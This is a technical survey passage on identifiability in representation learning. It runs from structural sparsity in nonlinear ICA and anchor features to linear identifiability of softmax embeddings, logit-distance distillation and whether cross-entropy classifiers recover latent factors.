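Suppose the analyst picks a model with the fewest dependencies among all those that fit the data. Call its latent variables $t$, and write $s = v(t)$. The proof that $t$ matches $s$ has four steps.

1. If $x_i$ depends on $s_j$, and $s_j$ depends on $t_k$, then $x_i$ depends on $t_k$, unless effects that pass through different latent variables cancel.
2. Since $v$ is invertible, we can pair each $s_j$ with a different rival variable on which it depends, and number that variable $t_j$. By step 1, the rival model has every dependency in the true pattern.
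3. The rival model has no more dependencies than the true one, so the two patterns are identical.
4. If $s_1$ also depended on $t_2$, every observed variable that $s_1$ influences would depend on $t_2$ and therefore, because the patterns are identical, on $s_2$. The condition rules this out.

Each $s_j$ is therefore a function of $t_j$ alone, and the data determine the latent variables up to their order and an invertible function of each. In the first pattern, for example, letting $s_1$ depend on both $t_1$ and $t_2$ would make $x_3$ depend on all three rival variables and so raise the count from six to seven.

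The argument never uses the independence of the latent variables, so a great deal rests on the absence of cancellation in step 1. A linear example with the first pattern shows what can go wrong. Let $s_1, s_2, s_3$ be independent standard Gaussians and

$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + s_3, \qquad x_3 = s_1 + s_3 .$$

Each variable has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1. The following model, with independent standard Gaussians $t_1, t_2, t_3$, has the same variances and covariances:

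$$x_1 = \sqrt2\,t_1, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,t_1 + \sqrt{\tfrac32}\,t_2, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,t_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\,t_2 + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\,t_3 .$$

It also has six dependencies. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ depend on $t_2$, but with opposite signs, so $t_2$ has no effect on their sum $x_1$. Zheng and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear mixing of Gaussian sources, with a stricter condition that accounts for cancellation. This pattern does not meet that condition.

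For nonlinear mixing, they assume that such cancellation does not occur and consider this almost always true in large samples. But the Darmois construction produces cancellation for any smooth mixing function. It makes $x_1$ depend on one new latent variable, $x_2$ on two and $x_3$ on three, which again gives six dependencies in total. For this pattern, counting dependencies therefore cannot distinguish the true latent variables from a Darmois mixture. Only the no-cancellation assumption can, and knowing that $f$ is well behaved is not enough to justify it, because the assumption also restricts the rival model.

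Counting dependencies is more useful when there are more latent variables. If ten latent variables form a ring and each observed variable depends on two neighbouring ones, there are 20 dependencies, whereas the Darmois construction applied in order around the ring generally has 55.

### When only some latent variables qualify

The 2022 theorem requires as many observed variables as latent ones. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) extended it to cases with more observed than latent variables, where the condition is easier to satisfy. In random patterns where each possible dependency was present with probability one half, the condition held far more often when there were more observed than latent variables, and the share of patterns that satisfied it approached 100% as the ratio of observed to latent variables grew.

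An observed variable depends on latent variable $j$ but not on $k$ with probability $\tfrac14$, so the probability that none of $m$ observed variables separates $j$ from $k$ in this way is $(3/4)^m$. Ten latent variables form 90 ordered pairs, and the expected number of pairs left unseparated is about 5 with ten observed variables, 0.3 with twenty and 0.001 with forty. The calculation assumes that each new observed variable has a new random pattern of dependence. A second microphone placed beside the first would repeat the first one's pattern and separate no further pairs.

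One latent variable that influences everything is enough to break the condition for all the others. If one speaker is so loud that every microphone picks her up, no microphone hears a quieter speaker without her. Zheng and Zhang deal with such cases by splitting the latent variables into two groups:

- The changing group may violate the condition, and its members may depend on one another in any way, but their distribution must change with an observed auxiliary variable.
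- The members of the stable group must be independent, must not change with the auxiliary variable, and must satisfy the condition when we ignore the changing group.

If the changing group has $n_D$ members, $n_D + 1$ sufficiently different values of the auxiliary variable are enough to separate it from the stable group. The data then determine each stable latent variable up to order and an invertible function, but determine the changing ones only as a block. If three of ten latent variables change, four values are enough, whereas the general theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner needs 21. Identifying the changing variables one by one takes $2n_D + 1$ values, and they must then be independent of one another given the auxiliary variable. Sparsity therefore reduces the number of values needed, but the changing variables must still vary with something the analyst records.

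### A more general criterion

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, study dependency patterns that are too dense for full recovery. They claim that, for any two groups of observed variables, the data still separate the latent variables that influence both groups from those that influence only one. Repeating this for many pairs of groups divides the latent variables into regions like those of a Venn diagram, and a latent variable that is alone in its region is identified individually.

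Their criterion, sufficient diversity, accepts a latent variable if it meets the 2022 condition. It also accepts one if some set of observed variables, which together depend on all the latent variables, has either of these properties:

- The latent variable is the only one that influences a particular member of the set and no other member.
- The latent variable is the only one that influences every member of the set except a particular one.

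The new criterion can hold even when the pattern is nearly fully connected. Suppose we add a global latent variable, such as the brightness of a scene, that influences all three observed variables in the first pattern. Latent variable 1 then fails the 2022 condition, because the global variable influences every observed variable that it does. Latent variable 1 still passes the new criterion, because it is the only latent variable that influences $x_1$ and $x_3$ but not $x_2$.

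The second pattern also passes, since latent variable 2 influences $x_2$ but not $x_1$. The theorem does not require the latent variables to be independent, yet $s_1$ and $s_1 + s_2$ fit the data as well as $s_1$ and $s_2$ do, with the same five dependencies and no cancellation. The published proof rules out such replacements in a step that treats the two latent variables as independent. If they are independent, any replacement for $s_2$ must have the same distribution given every value of $s_1$, so it can only be an increasing or decreasing function of $s_2$. The criterion therefore seems to need independence in cases like this one.

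In simulations with 10,000 data points, the learned latent variables correlated strongly with the true ones only when the pattern satisfied the criterion. The researchers also tested three leading disentanglement methods on three sets of images with known factors. They ran each method unchanged, with a penalty on the Jacobian, and with a penalty on the latent values, as in sparse coding, and measured disentanglement with two scores. The Jacobian penalty gave the best average in 16 of 18 comparisons, while the penalty on latent values improved on the original method in only six. Each average covers three random seeds, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. On one data set, for example, a method scored 0.712 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.710 without it. The results suggest that the Jacobian penalty is a useful bias in training, but they do not show that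 the images satisfy the criterion.

### Anchor features

An anchor feature is an observed variable that depends on only one latent variable. In text, a word that occurs only in discussions of sport would be an anchor for the topic of sport. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) proves identifiability when each latent variable has at least two anchors with the same average response to it. This condition is much stricter than structural sparsity, and the first pattern above has no anchors.

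We can find the anchors directly from the covariances of the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $h(s_1)$ plus independent noise, then each has the same covariance with any third variable $x_j$ as $h(s_1)$ does. So two observed variables whose covariances with all the others match are candidates for anchors of the same latent variable. The latent variables may be correlated, but not perfectly. If interest in sport and interest in politics always rose and fell together, an anchor word for sport would be as correlated with an anchor word for politics as with another anchor word for sport.

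*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relaxes the requirement of equal responses, so one anchor may, for example, respond twice as strongly as the other. It requires the response to be strictly increasing or decreasing, and shows that the correlations also determine the number of latent variables. It must assume that no two non-anchor variables have proportional correlations. Two neighbouring sensors that respond in the same way to the same mixture of two latent variables would violate this assumption and look like anchors of a single latent variable.

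Moran and colleagues' algorithm fits a decoder whose prior favours few links between latent and observed variables. It does not search the covariances, because deciding which are close enough to equal would take laborious tuning.

### Sparse effects of actions and time

The influences on the latent variables can also be sparse. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), Lachapelle and colleagues assume that an action usually affects only a few objects, and that objects usually interact with only a few others from one moment to the next. Zheng, Ng and Zhang took part of their assumptions and proof technique from this work.

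Suppose that the analyst records an action $a$ with several components, and that $s = v(t)$ relates the true latent variables to a rival's. As with other auxiliary variables, the volume term cancels, here when we differentiate with respect to one component $a_l$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log \hat p(t \mid a)}{\partial t_k\,\partial a_l} = \sum_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial t_k}\;\frac{\partial^2 \log p(s \mid a)}{\partial s_i\,\partial a_l} .$$

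If $a_l$ affects only $s_i$, the sum has a single term. Wherever the rival has no link between $a_l$ and $t_k$, the left side is zero, so $s_i$ cannot depend on $t_k$. A rival with only one link from $a_l$ therefore has a latent variable that matches $s_i$. For example, suppose there are two balls and each of two actions pushes a different one. A rival that uses the position of ball 1 and the sum of the two positions has three links instead of two, because pushing ball 1 changes both of its variables.

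The same reasoning applies when the latent variables of the previous moment replace actions, and interventions with unknown targets are a special case. If every action that moves a cup also moves its saucer, the actions cannot separate the cup from the saucer. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) therefore also covers graphs that allow only partial recovery. The 2021 experiments used controlled synthetic data.

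### Prediction tasks that use few latent variables

Labels for many tasks can play a similar role to actions. Suppose the latent variables are known up to an invertible linear map, and each task predicts a weighted sum of only a few of them. The weight vectors of the task heads, the parts of the network that compute these predictions, then behave like the data points in dictionary learning, with the latent axes as the atoms.

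Suppose there are three latent variables and each task depends on two of them. Twelve tasks, four for each pair of latent variables, then determine the latent axes up to order and scale if no two weight vectors are proportional. This follows from the pigeonhole argument for dictionaries. Three tasks would not be enough, because an analyst could use the three predictions as the latent variables, and each task would then depend on only one.

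Cancellation is harder here than under nonlinear mixing because one matrix must convert the weights of all the tasks, whereas the Jacobian between two nonlinear solutions can change from point to point. But latent variables that always appear in the same tasks remain mixed, and some tasks, such as judging whether a street looks busy, may use many latent variables.

### Does the premise hold?

Whether a pattern is sparse depends on how we record the data. Suppose each of the three observed variables in the first pattern depends on two latent variables, and we rotate the observations before storing them. In general, every stored variable then depends on all three latent variables. The rotation loses no information, but structural sparsity no longer holds. A Fourier transform has the same effect on an image, because a small spot that affects a few pixels affects nearly all the frequencies. The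 sparsity of actions' effects and of tasks does not depend on how we record the observations.

| What is sparse | What the analyst needs besides the data | Effect of rotating the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Links from latent to observed variables | Nothing | Generally destroys the sparsity |
| Anchor features | Nothing | Generally destroys the anchors |
| Links from actions or earlier states to latent variables | Recorded actions or the order in time | None |
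| Links from latent variables to predictions | Labels for many tasks | None |

The assumption is most plausible when each observed variable means something on its own, such as the activity of one gene. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that interactions in gene regulation and other living systems are often sparse. The assumption fails in their example of microphones crowded into one corner of a safari park, where each microphone records almost every animal.

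It is doubtful that the structural sparsity condition holds for pixels. A dependency counts if it exists for any value of the latent variables, so an object that can appear anywhere influences every pixel. One experiment used images of triangles that vary in rotation, width, height and grey level. The recovered latent variables looked like these four factors, and the researchers took this as a sign that their conditions may hold in practice. But any pixel that a triangle can cover depends on its grey level, so no pixel depends on the rotation, width or height without also depending on the grey level. The condition therefore fails for those three factors, and something else must explain the good result.

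Training methods also do not minimise the number of dependencies, because a count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The usual substitute is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, which can be lower for the wrong model. In the linear Gaussian example, this sum is 6 for the true mixing matrix and about 5.6 for its rival. The 2022 experiments used this sum as a penalty on the Jacobian of the unmixing function, the inverse of $f$. In the example, the inverse of the true matrix has nine non-zero entries and the rival's has six. The penalty is again lower for the rival, at about 3.4 compared with 4.5 for the true matrix.

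Zheng and Zhang note that the sum of absolute values penalises large entries more than small ones, unlike a count of nonzero entries. They compared it with two penalties that level off as entries grow, and chose one of these, the minimax concave penalty, based on the results. In simulations with twice as many observed as latent variables, their method recovered the latent variables better than a baseline whose data did not satisfy the condition. Such simulations show that training can succeed when the pattern is known to be sparse, but on real data the analyst sees only the fitted model's pattern.

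## What equal predictions determine about a network's last hidden layer

There are three separate questions about a trained neural network's activations. The first is whether retraining gives the same activations (statistical identifiability), and the second is whether the activations match the factors that generated the data (structural identifiability). The third is whether one layer's activations split into sparse features in only one way. This is an application of the theory of overcomplete dictionaries to a single network.

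The answer to the question about retraining is clearest for the last hidden layer. If two networks make exactly the same predictions and the vectors involved are varied enough, their activations in that layer agree up to an invertible linear map.

### The softmax model

Many networks end in the same way. All the layers up to the last hidden one turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, the embedding. Each possible output $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length, the unembedding. The dot product of the two is the output's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

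$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)} .$$

In an image classifier, $y$ is a class. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and several methods for training image networks without labels have this form.

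The weights of such a network are not identifiable, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Roeder and colleagues therefore asked whether the functions $f$ and $g$ are identifiable.

### The proof

Suppose that two networks, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, both have $M$-dimensional embeddings and give every output the same probability for every input.

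1. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the ratio $p(a \mid x)/p(b \mid x)$ is the same in both networks. The sum in the denominator of the softmax cancels from this ratio.
2. Taking logarithms gives
$$\big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x).$$
3. Choose $M$ pairs of outputs. Let the differences $g(a) - g(b)$ be the columns of a matrix $L$, and let the differences $g'(a) - g'(b)$ be the columns of $L'$. The $M$ equations then read $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$.
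4. If $L$ and $L'$ are invertible,
$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L L'^{-1})^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ is invertible and does not depend on $x$, so one linear map relates the two networks' embeddings for all inputs. (The last line of the published proof leaves out the transpose in $A$.) The argument resembles the one for auxiliary variables, where subtracting two log-densities removed the unknown Jacobian. Here the subtraction removes the normalising sum, and the outputs replace the values of the auxiliary variable.

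The differences between unembeddings are related by the inverse transpose of $A$, $g'(a) - g'(b) = A^{-\top}\big(g(a) - g(b)\big)$. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given input.

Reducing the ambiguity further requires more assumptions, because replacing $f$ with $Af$ and $g$ with $A^{-\top}g$ leaves every dot product unchanged for any invertible $A$.

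Suppose a network with two-dimensional embeddings has three outputs, with unembeddings (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (0, 0) for "maybe". If it gives them probabilities of 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 for some input, the embedding must be $(\ln 2, \ln 4)$, or about (0.69, 1.39). A second network gives the same probabilities for every input but has the unembeddings (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0), so its embedding for this input must be about (0, 0.69). The first coordinate is 0.69 in one network and 0 in the other, so its value means nothing by itself. Angles also differ between the networks. Two inputs with the perpendicular embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) in the second, which are 135 degrees apart. Equal predictions therefore do not determine the cosine between two embeddings, which some researchers use to measure similarity.

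### The diversity condition

The proof needs $M$ pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent. Since $K$ outputs have at most $K - 1$ independent differences, the network must have at least $M + 1$ outputs.

If we remove "maybe" from the example, the only difference vector is (1, −1), so the probabilities determine only $f_1 - f_2$. We can add any function of the input to both coordinates, such as the square of the sentence's length, without changing any prediction, so the two networks' embeddings may not be related by a linear map. An image classifier with ten classes has the same problem if its last hidden layer has hundreds of dimensions, because its predictions determine at most nine of them.

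Language models usually have enough outputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768-dimensional embeddings. Roeder and colleagues add that unembeddings drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability 1.

They assumed the condition for both networks. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove the theorem when only one network meets it, but also require that network's embeddings to span all $M$ dimensions. The diversity condition usually includes both requirements. Invertibility of $L$ alone gives $f(x) = Bf'(x)$ for some matrix $B$. If the vectors $f(x)$ also span all $M$ dimensions, $B$ has full rank and is therefore invertible.

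### Early tests

Roeder and colleagues compared embeddings with canonical correlation analysis. This method chooses a weighted sum of each network's coordinates so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of sums. The mean correlation across pairs is 1 if each embedding is an invertible linear function of the other, and 0 if the two are uncorrelated.

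In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the mean correlation between two networks rose to nearly its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained on small photographs, the correlation rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem does not strictly cover this comparison, because the four models have embeddings of different sizes and do not make identical predictions. It also does not apply to the earlier layers, because the models compute the scores from them nonlinearly.

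### Networks of different sizes

*All or None*, by Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), removes both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. Fix a reference output $y_0$ and write $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$. The predictions depend only on the dot products $f(x)^\top g_0(y)$. Let $\mathcal F$ be the span of the embeddings $f(x)$ and $\mathcal G$ the span of the unembedding differences $g_0(y)$. Any part of an embedding perpendicular to $\mathcal G$ has no effect on the predictions, and neither does any part of an unembedding difference perpendicular to $\mathcal F$.

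In their example, the embeddings lie in the plane of the first and second axes, and the unembedding differences lie in the plane of the first and third. The printed formula for the projector onto the second plane mistakenly uses the second axis instead of the first. The dot product of $(a, b, 0)$ and $(u, 0, v)$ is $au$, so the predictions depend only on the first of the three dimensions, and $b$ can be any function of the input and $v$ any function of the output.

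Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions in use the effective complexity. It is the rank of the matrix with a row for each input, a column for each output, and $f(x)^\top g_0(y)$ in each cell. The entries are log ratios of predicted probabilities, so networks with the same predictions have the same matrix and the same effective complexity, even if their embeddings differ in size.

Their theorem states that two networks make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their embeddings that affect the predictions, and a matching map relates the corresponding parts of their unembeddings. The rest of each embedding can differ in any way. If both networks have $M$ dimensions and one satisfies the diversity condition, the whole embedding affects the predictions in both networks, and the theorem reduces to the result that Roeder and colleagues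 proved.

### Linear properties that all or none share

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues ask whether a pattern in one network must appear in every network that makes the same predictions.

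They show that two such differences are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{easy} \mid x)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid x)} = \beta \, \ln\frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid x)}$$

for every text $x$ and some fixed $\beta \neq 0$. This equation involves only predictions, so it holds in all equivalent networks or in none. Outside that part of the space, the vectors may point anywhere.

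Another pattern concerns questions about a text. Let $s$ be a passage and $q$ the question "Is the text written in English?". A network represents the question linearly if the embedding of the passage followed by the question is an affine function of the embedding of the passage alone:

$$f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q \quad \text{for every } s.$$

If $f' = Af$, then $f'(s, q) = (A A_q A^{-1}) f'(s) + A a_q$, which has the same form, so the second network also represents the question linearly. When the diversity condition fails, Marconato and colleagues prove the same result for patterns that lie entirely in the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect predictions. A linear probe, a classifier that reads an answer from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, therefore also carries over to the second network.

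This explains how many networks could share a linear pattern, but not why any network has it. Without the diversity condition, the parts of the vectors that do not affect predictions could also be large and irregular. If so, they would dominate principal component plots, yet such plots of real language models often show clear parallel lines. Marconato and colleagues conclude that something beyond equal predictions limits which networks we observe. The diversity condition may happen to hold, or the training algorithm or architecture may make some of the equivalent networks more likely than others.

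### Close predictions with unrelated embeddings

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and often there is no exact optimum for them to reach. Softmax probabilities are always above zero, so they cannot exactly match real text, in which some sequences of words never occur. If every input has a single correct label, the training loss can approach zero as the scores grow, but never reaches it.

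The usual measure of how far one set of predictions $p$ is from another, $p'$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs. If $p$ is the true distribution, this is the amount by which the loss of the second network exceeds the lowest possible loss. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map relates their embeddings.

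Their construction permutes the outputs. Suppose a network sorts images into four classes using two-dimensional embeddings. The unembeddings have length $\rho$ and point east for cats, north for dogs, west for cars and south for trucks. Each image has an embedding of length 1 that points in the direction of its class. A second network is the same except that dogs and cars swap directions. In the first network, the embedding of a cat is the negative of the embedding of a car, and any linear map would preserve this relation. In the second network the two embeddings are perpendicular, so no linear map takes the first network's embeddings to the second's.

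| Length $\rho$ of the unembeddings | Probability of the correct class, both networks | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 0.5 |

As $\rho$ grows, both networks assign nearly all probability to the correct class. They still differ in which wrong class they make least likely, but this adds little to the KL divergence, which weights each output by its probability. The embeddings do not change. In a similar simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

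Training can also produce networks that perform equally well but have different embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed the trucks between the automobiles and the ships, and another placed them between the automobiles and the horses. The two had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is large, given that guessing at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. The experiment therefore shows less than the theorem, because the networks had similar losses but not similar predictions. Two dimensions are also far fewer than classifiers normally use.

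### Distances that give weight to unlikely outputs

Because the problem comes from outputs with tiny probabilities, a distance that gives them full weight can bound the difference between embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues first proposed one based on log-probabilities. For each output, they divide each network's log-probabilities by a measure of their spread, then take the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the networks. They take the largest of these values over the outputs, then repeat the calculation with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged.

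If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the two networks' representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 1 means unrelated. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two-dimensional representations and about 0.00065 for the 768-dimensional representations of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

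They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had closer predictions by this measure and more similar representations. With four or six classes, networks with closer predictions also tended to have more similar representations where the bound was uninformative, so the theorem may be stricter than necessary.

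A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure called the logit distance. This is the root mean square distance between the two networks' vectors of scores, after centring the scores to average zero for each input. In the four-class example it equals $\sqrt2\,\rho$, so it grows while the KL divergence vanishes. The paper proves that a small logit distance forces the embeddings to be close to linearly related.

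How close depends on the unembeddings. If their differences are very short in some direction, the embeddings can differ a lot along that direction with little effect on the scores. For example, if all the differences have length 0.01 or less along one axis, moving an embedding by one unit along it changes each log ratio by at most 0.01. Such a network only barely satisfies the diversity condition.

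The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability falls below some $\tau$ in either network:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\; d_{\text{KL}} .$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the KL divergence by at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared logit distance of more than 230,000, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for language models.

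The difference between the two measures matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. The 2026 paper compared students trained on the KL divergence with students trained on the logit distance. One data set contained synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, each with a labelled attribute such as the colour of its crest. The teachers learned to predict class and attribute from a ten-dimensional embedding.

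| | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute at random gives an accuracy of 0.03, so the first kind of student had lost almost everything that a linear probe could read from the teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the mean canonical correlation was 0.52 for KL students and 0.76 for logit students. Part of the gap may come from optimisation, because on the bird images the logit students ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Matching unlikely outputs could also make a student copy the teacher's noise. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with large language models.

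If two separately trained networks have a similar loss, that does not guarantee that a concept found in one is linearly readable in the other. A better test is to fit a linear map from one network's embeddings to the other's on some inputs and measure the error on other inputs. Researchers often find strong linear similarity between networks trained with the usual loss. The 2026 paper suggests that something other than similar loss must be responsible, such as what happens early in training.

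### Do different networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they get larger, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that the networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that an input's nearest neighbours in different networks overlap more when the networks are larger. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures.

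The theorem does not guarantee neighbour overlap, because an invertible linear map can change which points are neighbours. Of the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is closer to the origin, but multiplying the first coordinate by ten makes the second closer. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in two networks. Rotating a network's representations does not change CKA, but stretching them in one direction can. Two networks with identical predictions could therefore score poorly on both measures. The theorem also does not predict convergence between an image network and a language model, because they have no outputs in common.

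Several papers in 2026 disputed what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" version, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. Its evidence is that, after the similarity scores are calibrated, neighbour overlap still grows with network size, but most of the growth in CKA disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the maximum score over many layers can cause this disappearance, so the question of global convergence remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to the global pattern of relations among inputs, but is much weaker under measures that require distances to agree more strictly.

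Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that randomly initialised models are more similar to one another than trained ones are. It attributes this to the models' shared architecture. Among trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. A high similarity score between two trained networks is therefore hard to interpret without the score for untrained versions of the same networks.

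## Whether the last hidden layer recovers the factors that generated the data

The retraining theorem relates two networks to each other, so it cannot explain why ideas such as gender or language often correspond to directions in a network's last hidden layer. One proposed explanation is that if a network predicts well enough, its embedding is a linear function of the factors that generated its data. This would be structural identifiability up to a linear map, and proving it requires assumptions about the data as well as the network.

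Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a theorem of this kind for ordinary classifiers. These networks train by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability they assign to the correct class.

### The premises

1. There are finitely many classes, all equally common. Each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The class vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane, so there are at least $d+1$ of them.
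2. Each image has a latent vector $z$, also of length 1. Within class $c$, it follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round Gaussian cloud. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c^\top z}$, so the latent vectors cluster around $v_c$, more tightly for larger $\kappa$.
3. A continuous function $g$ turns $z$ into the image $x = g(z)$. It is injective, so no two latent vectors give the same image.
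4. The network has a $d$-dimensional embedding $f(x)$ and a linear classifier on top of it. Together they reach the lowest possible expected loss.

The theorem states that the embedding is then an invertible linear function of $z$.

### Where the linearity comes from

At the lowest possible loss, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the true probabilities as

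$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, v_c^\top z}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\kappa\, v_{c'}^\top z}} .$$

This is a softmax model with embedding $z$ and unembeddings $\kappa v_c$. The process that generated the data therefore has the same form as the network, and the retraining theorem applies with this process in place of the second network. Taking the log of the ratio of two class probabilities gives

$$(w_c - w_{c'})^\top f(g(z)) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'})^\top z ,$$

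where $w_c$ is the network's unembedding for class $c$. The differences $v_c - v_{c'}$ span all $d$ dimensions, so $f(g(z))$ must be linear in $z$. The mixing function $g$ can be as complicated as we like, because the class probabilities depend on the image only through $z$.

Suppose that $d = 2$ and $\kappa = 5$, with class vectors (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (−1, 0) for trucks. An image with $z = (0.6, 0.8)$ has probabilities of 0.269 for cat, 0.731 for dog and 0.0007 for truck. The log ratio of cat to truck is 6, which equals $5 \times 2z_1$, so $z_1 = 0.6$. The log ratio of cat to dog is −1, which equals $5(z_1 - z_2)$, so $z_2 = 0.8$. The class probabilities, including those of the wrong classes, therefore determine the latent vector, even though each training image is labeled with only one class.

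The linearity thus depends on premise 2, which makes the log ratios of the class probabilities linear in $z$. They would also be linear in $z$ if each class had a round Gaussian distribution centered on its class vector, with the same width for every class. If the log ratios were linear in some other function of the factors, the embedding would recover that function instead.

We can describe the same images in several ways. For example, we can give an object's size as its diameter or its area, and each determines the other. If the log ratios are linear in the diameter, the embedding is linear in the diameter but not in the area. By the theorem, the embedding is linear in the coordinates in which the evidence for one class over another adds up, and these may not be the ones people use.

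The premise that all classes are equally common is less restrictive than some of the others. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real classes are rarely equally common, but unequal shares only add a constant to each log ratio, which a classifier can absorb if it has a bias term (a constant added to each class's score).

### Simulations

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues simulated 1,000 latent vectors and turned them into observations with a random invertible neural network. They trained a second network to predict the classes, then measured how much of the variance in the true latent vectors a linear function of the embedding explained on held-out data. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

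| Latent dimensions | Classes | Distribution around the class vector | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 82.1 |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 97.5 |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 50$ | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian | 99.6 |
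| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4 |

The first five rows satisfy the assumptions about the data, so the low scores among them come from training that stops short of the optimum. With $\kappa = 50$ in the example above, the probability of a truck falls to about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. An error in such a small probability barely changes the loss, but the first latent coordinate depends on that probability. Reizinger and colleagues likewise suggest that when classes hardly overlap, coarse features already bring the loss close to its minimum and training stalls. In a related task that treats each training example as its own class, larger training batches reduced the problem.

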